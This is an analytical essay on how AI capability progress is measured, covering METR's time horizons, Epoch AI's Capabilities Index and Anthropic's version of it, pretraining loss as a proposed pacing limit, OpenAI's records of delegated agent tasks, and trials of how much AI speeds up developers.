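The scale depends on how long people take to do each task, which METR knows much less precisely than its chart implies. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead. These include most of the tasks of 8 hours or more, which matter most for current models. When METR does measure a task, typically about four people attempt it.

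METR treats the time each task takes people as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published on LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final horizons. This widened the horizons' intervals by 14%, which is small compared with the uncertainty already in the estimate for Opus 4.6.

METR also counts only successful human attempts, because people often fail for reasons that have little to do with the length of the task. That is a reasonable choice, but if some of the failures came from difficulty, the published horizons are too short. Suppose two people finish a task in 2 and 3 hours, and a third gives up after 6. The geometric mean of the two successes is 2.4 hours. Counting the third attempt as a success at 6 hours would raise the mean to 3.3 hours, an increase of 35%, and that person might have needed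 even longer to finish. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

Skilled people differ a lot in speed, so METR's sample could be faster or slower than the professionals readers have in mind. This hypothetical error had the largest effect. ErnestScribbler found that if it were as large as the typical spread between people, it would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon measured at one 40-hour work week could then be anything from about 17 to 92 hours.

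Doubling times, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because if all of METR's human times are too short by a factor of 2.3, horizons of 2, 4 and 8 hours become 4.6, 9.2 and 18.4 hours, and each is still twice the one before. The error also matters less when progress is fast. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at the rate in the November update it shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by a little over four months.

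The measured doubling time will be wrong if the error in METR's task times grows with task length. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had timed stronger people on its harder tasks, and asked METR for the data needed to check. METR's figure might be right for 1-hour tasks, while the typical professional would need 20 hours for the tasks it lists as 10 hours. A rise that METR records as 1 to 10 hours (3.3 doublings) would then be 1 to 20 hours (4.3 doublings), and a measured doubling time of 4 months would really be 3.1 months. If the typical professional needed only 5 hours for those tasks, the true doubling time would be 5.7 months.

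Errors of this size would change forecasts considerably, but the horizon would still be growing exponentially. The doubling time would go from 4 months to a year or more only if METR's figure for the long tasks were too high by a factor of almost five relative to its figure for the short ones. An error that large is hard to rule out for tasks that nobody has timed, though experts would have to be overestimating very badly how long those tasks take.

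### Whether every doubling is equally hard

METR fits its curve by assuming that each doubling of a task's human time makes it harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, dropped this assumption. They used item response theory to estimate the difficulty of the 228 tasks from the results of 26 models, and let the effect of each doubling vary to fit the data.

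One study found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for models than tasks that take 2 minutes, but that difficulty rises fairly steadily with human time outside that range. A model whose time horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold.

To check that the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian predicted results on task families they had left out of the fit. Their method did better on average than a method closely related to METR's on all 12 measures they tried. Most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. For the strongest models, the methods gave nearly the same curves.

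This result therefore does little to change METR's estimates for current models, but it complicates the history of the trend. At the start of 2024, the best models, from the GPT-4 generation, had horizons of several minutes. By early 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had reached an hour. Part of that rise was in the range where longer tasks were hardly any harder. This may be one reason METR measured such fast growth since 2024, and it is a reason not to project the 89-day doubling time into the future.

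Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also calculated an ability score for each model that isn't expressed in hours. They rescaled these scores with two constants, chosen to fit the logarithms of METR's horizons as closely as possible, and the match was almost perfect, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be exact). The steady rise is therefore not just a product of METR's choice of unit. But one of the constants sets the slope, so the match doesn't show whether a doubling takes three months or seven.

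They also warn that tasks longer than the current ones, which take up to 30 hours, may not follow the same pattern. Difficulty could level off again or rise more steeply. The tasks METR added in November are in this range. If a 100-hour task is mostly a series of 10-hour tasks that an agent can check as it goes, the horizon could jump with little improvement in the model. The horizon could stall if long projects require an ability that shorter ones do not.

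Gregory Lewis raises a more basic objection in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026). He argues that a model's time horizon is roughly an exponential function of its total score on METR's tasks, probably because of how long people take to do things. For example, a test might have 12 tasks, each taking people twice as long as the one before, from 1 minute up to 34 hours. If a model masters one more task every four months, its score rises by about 8 percentage points each time and its horizon doubles. Over time, the score therefore rises in a straight line while the horizon grows exponentially.

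Lewis adds that if capability were proportional to hours, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be greater than all earlier progress combined. The horizon rose from 5.3 hours to about 12, so the arithmetic is right, but few people would believe that much progress happened in those two and a half months. On a logarithmic scale, the step is only slightly more than one doubling.

The objection is a good one against reading the chart as exponential growth in intelligence. It is weaker against the practical claim, because the length of a task is not arbitrary to someone who wants it done. A company that can hand over week-long projects instead of day-long ones is in a different position, however the underlying ability is growing.

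### The growth rate and the level

Despite these criticisms, the evidence still supports rapid exponential growth, at least for software tasks that a program can score. The trend held when METR changed its tasks, when ErnestScribbler changed the human times and when Nguyen and Fithian changed the curve. These checks aren't fully independent, because they use overlapping data. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* points out that METR's old and new collections share 155 tasks. The rate of growth is also less certain than the trend itself. METR's own estimates of the doubling time range from 89 to 196 days, depending on the starting year and the tasks, and forecasts for 2028 differ greatly depending on which estimate is used.

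The level is much less certain. "About a work week" is best read as between two days and two weeks of well-specified work by a person new to the project. The full uncertainty is wider, because this range accounts for errors in the human times but not for the small number of long tasks. The estimate is still informative because it rules out a level as low as the few minutes of work that GPT-4 could manage in 2023.

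Someone forecasting when models will be ten times as capable on this scale can tolerate uncertainty about their current level. A developer deciding whether to release a model usually can't, because it needs to know what the model is unable to do. That depends on the upper end of the interval, which for Opus 4.6 was 66 hours, although the longest tasks in the test took about 30 hours.

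## Putting many tests on one scale

METR measures progress over many years in hours of human work, so it needs a human time for every task. Most benchmarks have no human times, and most separate the best models for only a year or two. But the periods when they are useful overlap, and many models have taken both an older test and a newer one, so researchers can use those models' scores to put the tests on one long scale. Epoch AI's December 2025 *Rosetta Stone* paper, written with two Google DeepMind researchers, describes a way to do this. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method to give each model a single score. The index includes 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

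### Joining tests through shared models

The method is a form of item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. If C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, the formula is:

- expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−x))
- where x = α × (C − D)

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. METR fits the same kind of curve for its time horizons, but it measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it, while the index infers difficulty from the models' scores.

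A model that scores fairly well on one test and poorly on another shows how far apart the tests are in difficulty. For example, Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists a version of GPT-5 mini that scored 78% on a mock school mathematics contest and 19% on FrontierMath. Such a model can also link models that never took the same test. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 0.1, an old model scores 50% on the old test, and a new model scores 50% on the new test. A third model scores 73% on the old test and 18% on the new one, which puts it 10 points above the old test's difficulty and 15 points below the new test's. The new test is therefore 25 points harder than the old one, and the new model is 25 points more capable than the old model.

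In practice, a program has to estimate the slopes as well. The paper's data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but included only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty for extreme values. The estimated capabilities rise steadily over time, and the method doesn't assume this trend, because it uses no release dates or information about computing power.

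Scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 20 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. The paper set the zero point and unit by giving an old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These numbers are arbitrary, so it makes no sense to call GPT-5 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

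### Each test has a limited range

Two models at 150 and 160 would get these scores on tests with a slope of 0.1:

| Difficulty of the test | Model at 150 | Model at 160 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 97.1% | 98.9% | 1.8 |
| 135 | 81.8% | 92.4% | 10.6 |
| 155 | 37.8% | 62.2% | 24.5 |
| 175 | 7.6% | 18.2% | 10.6 |
| 195 | 1.1% | 2.9% | 1.8 |

The two models' scores differ by about 24 points on the test of difficulty 155 and by about 2 points on the test of difficulty 115. Scores near 100% are less noisy, but even after adjusting for that with the formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, it would take about 15 tests of difficulty 115 to separate the models as well as one test of difficulty 155.

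The lower a test's slope, the wider its useful range. WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, and the puzzle test ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. If the best models gain 15 points a year, WeirdML stays in that range for more than two years and ARC-AGI for less than one, though ARC-AGI separates models better during that time. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on LessWrong, describes this as a choice for test builders, who can write a thousand questions of similar difficulty to measure a narrow range precisely, or vary the difficulty to cover a wide range with more noise.

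Joining tests preserves the old tests' results, but the scale still needs hard tests at the top. Suppose the hardest test has a slope of 0.1. Moving from 50% to 51% then corresponds to 0.4 points of capability, while moving from 98% to 99% corresponds to 7 points, or almost half a year of progress. An error in the answer key for one question in a hundred could produce a gap that large. Tests that are still too hard cause a similar problem, because very low scores give little information about the tests' difficulty. The *Rosetta Stone* paper reports that its difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks may be too high for this reason.

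Epoch AI points out that the index has no maximum score. But it currently includes a model only if at least four of the model's test scores fall between 10% and 90%, after adjustments such as correcting for guessing. A model that scored above 90% on nearly every test would therefore have no ECI.

### What the Bayesian version changed

The paper gave each model the value that fitted best. To draw error bars, it moved that value until the fit became 5% worse. The 5% was a convention, so the bars did not show how likely a model's true value was to fall within them.

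In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced a Bayesian version, which calculates how probable different values are given the data. It normally produces 4,000 complete sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, in which more probable values appear more often. A model's ECI is its average capability across these sets, and its 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. The new version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, so noisier ones have less influence.

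Another benefit, according to Barry in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, is that models can be compared directly. If one model is ahead of another in 3,600 of the 4,000 sets, there is a 90% probability that it is more capable, even if their intervals overlap. This holds only if the formula is right, because the intervals don't account for errors in it.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals because their scores define the scale. Any uncertainty about the gap between them shows up in the intervals of the other models. For example, a model at 174 is 1.2 times that gap above GPT-5, and its interval shows how uncertain the 1.2 is.

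The new version also handles perfect scores awkwardly. Its formula for noise does not allow a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI replaces it with 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. For example, on a test with a slope of 0.1, a model has to be 69 points above the difficulty for an expected score of 99.9%, but only 46 points above it for 99%. A perfect score on 50 questions cannot show which expected score is right, since even a model with a 98% chance of answering each question correctly would get all 50 right more than a third of the time.

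### Evidence that progress sped up

Epoch AI used the index to test whether the pace of progress changed between December 2021 and December 2025. It compared two ways of fitting the scores of the 17 models that set a new record in that period: one straight line, or two lines that met at a break. The best-fitting break was in April 2024, when the rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, which Epoch AI rounds to a 90% acceleration.

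The size and date of the change are both uncertain. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date of the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Two lines fitted better than one in 80% to 90% of resampled datasets, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra line. Epoch AI did not try a smooth curve, so progress may instead have sped up gradually.

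Short series of records can also suggest an acceleration by chance. *Rosetta Stone* simulated steady progress, and its detection method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a positive result would raise the probability of one from 50% to only 72%. On the real data, the method detected a 1.95-fold increase in the rate of progress in spring 2024, just under the twofold change the researchers were looking for.

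Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a stronger test because it judges trends by how well they predict later results. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for four measures and checked each curve's predictions, mainly for the following six months. The ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale and an index of mathematics tests all showed strong signs of acceleration. Separate lines for models that reason at length before answering and for other models described the data best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate remains uncertain.

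The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for such conditions. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed an acceleration. The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, which are well suited to reinforcement learning. They also share data, since the main tests in the mathematics index also count towards the ECI.

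Progress has remained fast since then. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, higher than Epoch would have predicted from the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5, which came out 15 months earlier, scored 24 points lower, a difference of about 19 points a year.

### Anthropic's own index

Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, which adds internal tests and unreleased models. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a web page that summarises the method, traces the AECI to the company's safety evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026. Because the method works with missing results, Anthropic can combine public and internal tests even if few models have been run on both. Models and tests are also on the same scale, so Anthropic can see which tests have become too easy for a new model.

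The AECI has some advantages over the public index, because Anthropic can score a model before release and write hard internal tests that other developers never see. But outsiders cannot check those tests. If they overrepresent the kind of work Anthropic trains its models for, the company's progress will look faster than it would on a broader selection of tests. AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable, even though both are often around 150.

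Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 fits a line to the scores of eight models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, that were each the company's most capable at the time. The line rises 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, scored 1 point above it, which is within the margin of error. Opus 4.7 was also less capable than Mythos Preview, so its score does not show what happened at the frontier.

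Anthropic's estimates of the acceleration depend heavily on where it places the break. Progress became 1.9 times as fast with a break at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast with a break at Opus 4.6. The higher figure comes from a jump over about two months. Mythos Preview is good evidence that a large jump happened, but one model isn't enough to show that later progress will be as fast.

### Uneven abilities and the choice of tests

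Giving each model one number assumes that models that are better at one thing tend to be better at everything. This is roughly true. In the *Rosetta Stone* paper, capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks.

The exceptions follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Gemini models tended to do the opposite. A separate analysis by Greg Burnham found that a second number, which he called "Claudiness", explained much of what overall capability did not. It was high for models that were strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. Adding coding tests to the index would therefore favor Claude models, and adding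 image tests would favor Gemini models, even if the models themselves stayed the same.

A benchmark's weight also depends on factors unrelated to its importance. The method treats each benchmark as a single item, however many questions it has. If Epoch AI split one benchmark into two similar halves, that benchmark would count about twice as much. Using the results for individual questions would avoid this, but many benchmarks have no published results at that level.

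The choice of tests seems to matter less for the overall growth rate. The researchers dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, and the yearly gain in the paper's units mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the full set. They also compared tests that developers had reported in their announcements with tests they hadn't. Capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported tests, equal to about two and a half months of progress, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Neither check would reveal a bias that nearly all the benchmarks share, such as a lack of long, messy tasks.

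Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with an overall score of 155 might score 160 in mathematics, which means it does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with an overall score of 160. Someone worried about cyberattacks should look at the cybersecurity index, because a model specialised in hacking could have a low overall score.

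### Whether every point is the same size

The claim that progress became twice as fast depends on the assumption that a point in 2025 represents as much improvement as a point in 2022. Lewis argues that nothing justifies this assumption. He compares it to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 130 to 145.

The size of a point depends partly on the formula. Suppose the best model's score on one test rises from 50% to 73%, then 88%, then 95% over three years. With a slope of 0.1, the formula turns this into steady progress of about 10 points a year. A straight-line formula would show progress slowing, from 23 percentage points in the first year to 15 and then 7. The *Rosetta Stone* paper tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and the line fitted the full set of scores as well as the curve did. Lewis considers this a minor problem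 because the choice of formula changes details but leaves the broad picture much the same.

His more serious objection is that people write new tests to separate the models that exist at the time. The fit can separate a change in the models from a change in the tests only if we assume that every test follows the same curve, apart from its difficulty and slope. Without that assumption, the scores show which of two models is better but not by how much.

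Lewis thinks this could explain the apparent acceleration of 2024. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as many new tests in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are what they do best. Tests released since 2024 also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older tests. If the index now puts more weight on what reasoning models do well, it will show faster progress even if their other abilities improved no faster than before. METR's measure could have a similar bias, because its shortest tasks came from a different collection than most of its longer ones.

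Epoch AI says the scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. This restates the assumption without defending it. A better argument is that the acceleration disappears only if a point above about 127, the level of the best models in April 2024, is worth roughly half as much as a point below it. A shift towards mathematics and coding tests could justify that difference for the ECI, but the mathematics index, which has always covered one subject, also accelerated.

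Lewis notes that the only older test in the mathematics index has a slope 30% to 40% lower than the others, and that the acceleration there looks smaller. This weakens the reply but doesn't refute it. Models probably did start improving faster at mathematics and programming in 2024, though how much faster depends on the scale. The evidence that AI improved faster in general is much weaker.

Some comparisons hold even if a point represents more capability in one part of the scale than in another. If one developer's best score rose from 150 to 160 in 6 months and another's took 12, the first developer was twice as fast over that range. Delays between developers can also be measured without equal units. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight model scored about the same on cybersecurity as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Stretching or squeezing the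 scale would not change that delay, though choosing different tests could.

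## Measures that need no test questions

Epoch AI can extend its index upwards only if someone writes a harder test, but some kinds of evidence don't require one. A developer can measure how well a model predicts ordinary text, or how often agents finish the work its staff give them. Anyone with enough volunteers can run an experiment on how much faster people work with AI.

### Predicting the next token

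A language model is first pretrained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Later stages, mainly reinforcement learning, teach it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts unseen text before those later stages. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most methods in modern AI merely harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict. Pachocki wants developers to adopt loss as a shared measure of progress.

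The calculation is simple, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. For every token in the text, the tester looks up the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and takes the negative natural logarithm. The average of these numbers is the loss, also known as log-perplexity. Suppose a line of code has three tokens. An older model gives them probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%, and a newer one gives them 90%, 50% and 20%:

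- loss of the older model: (0.11 + 0.69 + 2.30)/3 = 1.03
- loss of the newer model: (0.11 + 0.69 + 1.61)/3 = 0.80

The whole improvement comes from the hardest token. A loss of 1.03 means the model gives the right token a geometric mean probability of about 36%, and a loss of 0.80 means about 45%.

Measuring a model's loss, or how badly it predicts text, requires no questions or answer key because the text already contains the right answers. The loss can't fall to zero, since no model can predict every choice a writer makes, such as the name of a variable. Nobody knows how low it can go. Once models get close to that floor, loss will also stop distinguishing between them, but in 2026 the loss of OpenAI's models was still falling, and faster than before.

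### The sudden fall in 2026

In November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of held-out text from the company's own codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to these losses for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). In their fit, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

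The factor of seven depends on the first line, which averages an early drop in loss and a long flat stretch before the break. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released within about a year of each other, and then hardly changed. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 on this measure almost three years later. Progress in 2026 was therefore far faster than during the flat stretch, but not clearly faster than between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

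gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, on LessWrong, offers a mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ideas and then made use of computing power that had become available in the meantime. If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. But Pachocki thinks a similar burst of advances could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. The next few models should show which of them is closer to the truth.

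OpenAI's method of measurement could also explain some of the pattern. Toby Ord, a philosopher, worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, could also distort the results, because OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o and its figures may not correct for the change.

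Suppose the old tokenizer cuts a file into 1,000 tokens and a model's average loss per token is 0.91, for a total loss of 910. If the new tokenizer cuts the same file into 950 longer tokens and the model predicts the file equally well, the total is still 910 but the average rises to 0.96. That increase is larger than two years of improvement at the old rate. The tokenizer changed in 2024, so the change can't explain the drop in 2026, though it may have hidden some improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

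Ord also objects that recent models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code more than on other text. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured how well 19 open-weight reasoning models predict web text, code and miscellaneous text, all newer than the models' training data. Models that predicted one kind of text well tended to predict the others well too. This suggests that OpenAI's choice of code matters little, unless OpenAI changed its training data much more than the developers of those 19 models did.

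### Gains that loss misses

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to Pachocki less than two weeks later. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's own loss curve and calls loss an excellent research tool, because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. To show how much that can be, he compared losses with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his article, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

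| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The o3 model scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. At Anthropic's trend of 13.6 points a year, a gain that large takes about 19 months. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so ranking the two by loss would put the weaker model first. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

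Ivanov estimated roughly how much progress in general does not show up as lower loss. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the public index, the ECI, from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points per year of release, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. About half of the progress (52%, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%) therefore came from something other than lower loss. He is unsure whether the same holds for closed models.

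Comparing developers by loss is also hard. If OpenAI reported a loss of 0.76 and Anthropic 0.70, Anthropic would not necessarily be ahead, because each company measures loss on its own code and Anthropic's may be more repetitive. According to oaoage, Kaplan considers only the slopes comparable. But slopes also depend on the text. If half of a codebase is boilerplate that every model predicts perfectly, the average loss falls half as fast as the loss on the other half. To compare their models directly, developers would have to test them on the same unseen text and correct for their different tokenizers, as Ivanov did for open-weight models.

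### Loss as a speed limit

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz considers loss a much better basis than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

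Kaplan accepts that loss could play a part but sees drawbacks to using it alone. According to oaoage, he warns that developers can change the figure by choosing a different training set-up or test format. A limit on loss would also push them towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Lorica adds a concern from Anthropic's reply, that developers could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. If Ivanov's estimate carried over to closed models, freezing loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

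In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support limits on loss as one part of a wider scheme, but think developers could game them. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its loss on ordinary text would be infinite because it would give every Z a probability of zero. A less obvious trick would be to leave some code out of pretraining and teach it to the model later. Developers normally gain from a high benchmark score, but under a limit on loss they would gain from making a model look worse than it is.

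A loss limit also requires a specific number, and nobody can tell in advance what a model with a given loss will be able to do. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. At the 2026 rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in about five to six months. But OpenAI knows what happened at 0.76 only because it tested the model. A developer who wants to rule out a particular dangerous ability still has to test for it.

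### Work that staff hand over to agents

A developer can also keep records of how agents do on the work its staff give them. New projects replace finished ones, and people hand over harder tasks as agents improve, so the supply of difficult tasks renews itself. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated how often coding agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

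| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The averages therefore depend on what staff choose to delegate. If agents wrote only that kind of code in March, but in October two-fifths of their tasks were monitoring and the rest were still writing that code, the average would rise from 25% to about 47% even if the success rate for each type of work stayed the same. A shift that large is unlikely, but a smaller one could account for part of the rise.

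Records of delegated tasks can also understate progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks. If the tasks within each time band also became harder, the agents improved more than the table shows. To compare models on tasks of the same difficulty, OpenAI could give new models a sample of the tasks its staff delegated in March, but that sample would be a fixed benchmark and would eventually become too easy for newer models.

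The September report also announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, OpenAI's agents finished only about a third of the 4-to-8-hour tasks without help. Both can be true, because an announcement that a system can do some multi-day tasks gives little idea of how often it succeeds, even at shorter ones.

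### Naam's case against extrapolated horizons

Naam sees these records, together with similar ones from Google, as proof that influential charts of AI progress are wrong. He converted the ECI scores of each company's models into METR time horizons to estimate how long a task they should manage at 80% success. His estimates were 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's records and 41 times the one in Google's. He also extrapolated the trend of the best models to 1 September and got 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. Between June and October, OpenAI's horizon also grew far more slowly than the extrapolations implied.

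He attributes this to benchmarks favouring tasks a program can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. Naam lists three replies from critics: the ECI may be a poor basis for the comparison, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and some of the recorded tasks may have been impossible. The first has some force, because the long horizons were converted from another scale and METR did not measure them on those models. Naam can't settle the second, because Anthropic has not released comparable data.

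The reply about impossible tasks matters most for the 80% horizon. Suppose 15% of the tasks that staff delegate are impossible as described. An agent then has to succeed on 94% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall. On the curve in the worked example for METR's method, that shortens the 80% horizon by a factor of four. If more than 20% of the tasks are impossible, no agent can reach 80% at any length. The same 15% share of impossible tasks shortens the 50% horizon by only about 30%.

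A rough calculation from OpenAI's figures shows how much the choice of level matters. If the tasks in the two bands typically take people 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's type of curve through the two success rates gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon is close to Naam's figure and barely grew. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the 3.6 months in METR's latest update. Two averages are very little data for fitting a curve, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the tasks in the data. Still, Naam's finding of slow growth seems to depend on the success rate he chose. The two horizons could have moved so differently because some tasks are impossible, or because agents have become better at hard tasks without becoming more reliable on easy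 ones.

Naam's point about the level is stronger. Even at 50% success, 2.2 hours is only about a twentieth of the work week that METR's tasks suggest for GPT-6 Astra. Part of the gap may arise because METR times newcomers. If they need three times as long as OpenAI's own staff, the 18-fold gap shrinks to sixfold. That is still large, so a manager should not expect an agent to handle a week of ordinary research alone just because it passes week-long test tasks.

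### Experiments on how much AI speeds people up

Even a complete record of agents' successes would not show how much more people get done with their help. An agent that finishes half of its tasks may save a researcher many hours, or the researcher may spend as many hours checking and repairing the other half. An experiment can measure the net effect: developers list tasks they already plan to do, and researchers randomly allow or forbid AI on each task, then compare the working times.

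METR ran a randomised trial of this kind in 2025 and found that early-2025 models slowed experienced open-source developers down. Those models are long out of date, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes newer data suggesting that recent models materially speed developers up. The earlier result is still a warning that a model can do well on benchmarks and yet waste skilled people's time.

METR now considers this type of trial unreliable, partly because AI has become so useful. Some developers declined to take part, or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up, because the trial might have required them to work without it. This makes the measured effect too small. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 10 hours without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them. AI then cuts the total from 100 hours to 75, a speed-up of 33%. If the developer withholds three of those five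 tasks, AI cuts the total for the remaining seven from 70 hours to 60, and the trial measures a speed-up of only 17%.

Many developers also run agents on several tasks at once, so the time spent on each task no longer shows how much they get done. For example, someone who needs 3 hours per task without AI may run three tasks at once and finish them all in 4 hours. Each task then seems to take a third longer, although the developer finishes the work more than twice as fast. A trial could avoid this by randomising whole weeks instead of tasks, but it would need many more volunteers, and they would have to give up AI for a week at a time. METR is changing its studies and exploring other approaches, such as having software estimate the time saved from transcripts of agents' work.

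Even a large saving of time doesn't necessarily save money, either. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents can cost up to $23,000 a day in computing for a single researcher. A whole project also speeds up less than the individual tasks AI helps with. If coding takes half of a team's time and AI makes it four times as fast, the team works only 1.6 times as fast. In its September report, OpenAI likewise expects overall research progress to lag behind its figures for code and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks.

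### Who can produce and check the numbers

The three measures differ in what they cover and in how far outsiders can check them:

| Measure | What it shows | Main ways it can mislead | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | How well a model predicts text before later training | Misses reinforcement learning; depends on the text and tokenizer | The developer, except for models with public weights |
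| Records of real work | How often agents finish staff tasks without help | Staff change what they delegate; some tasks may be impossible | The developer |
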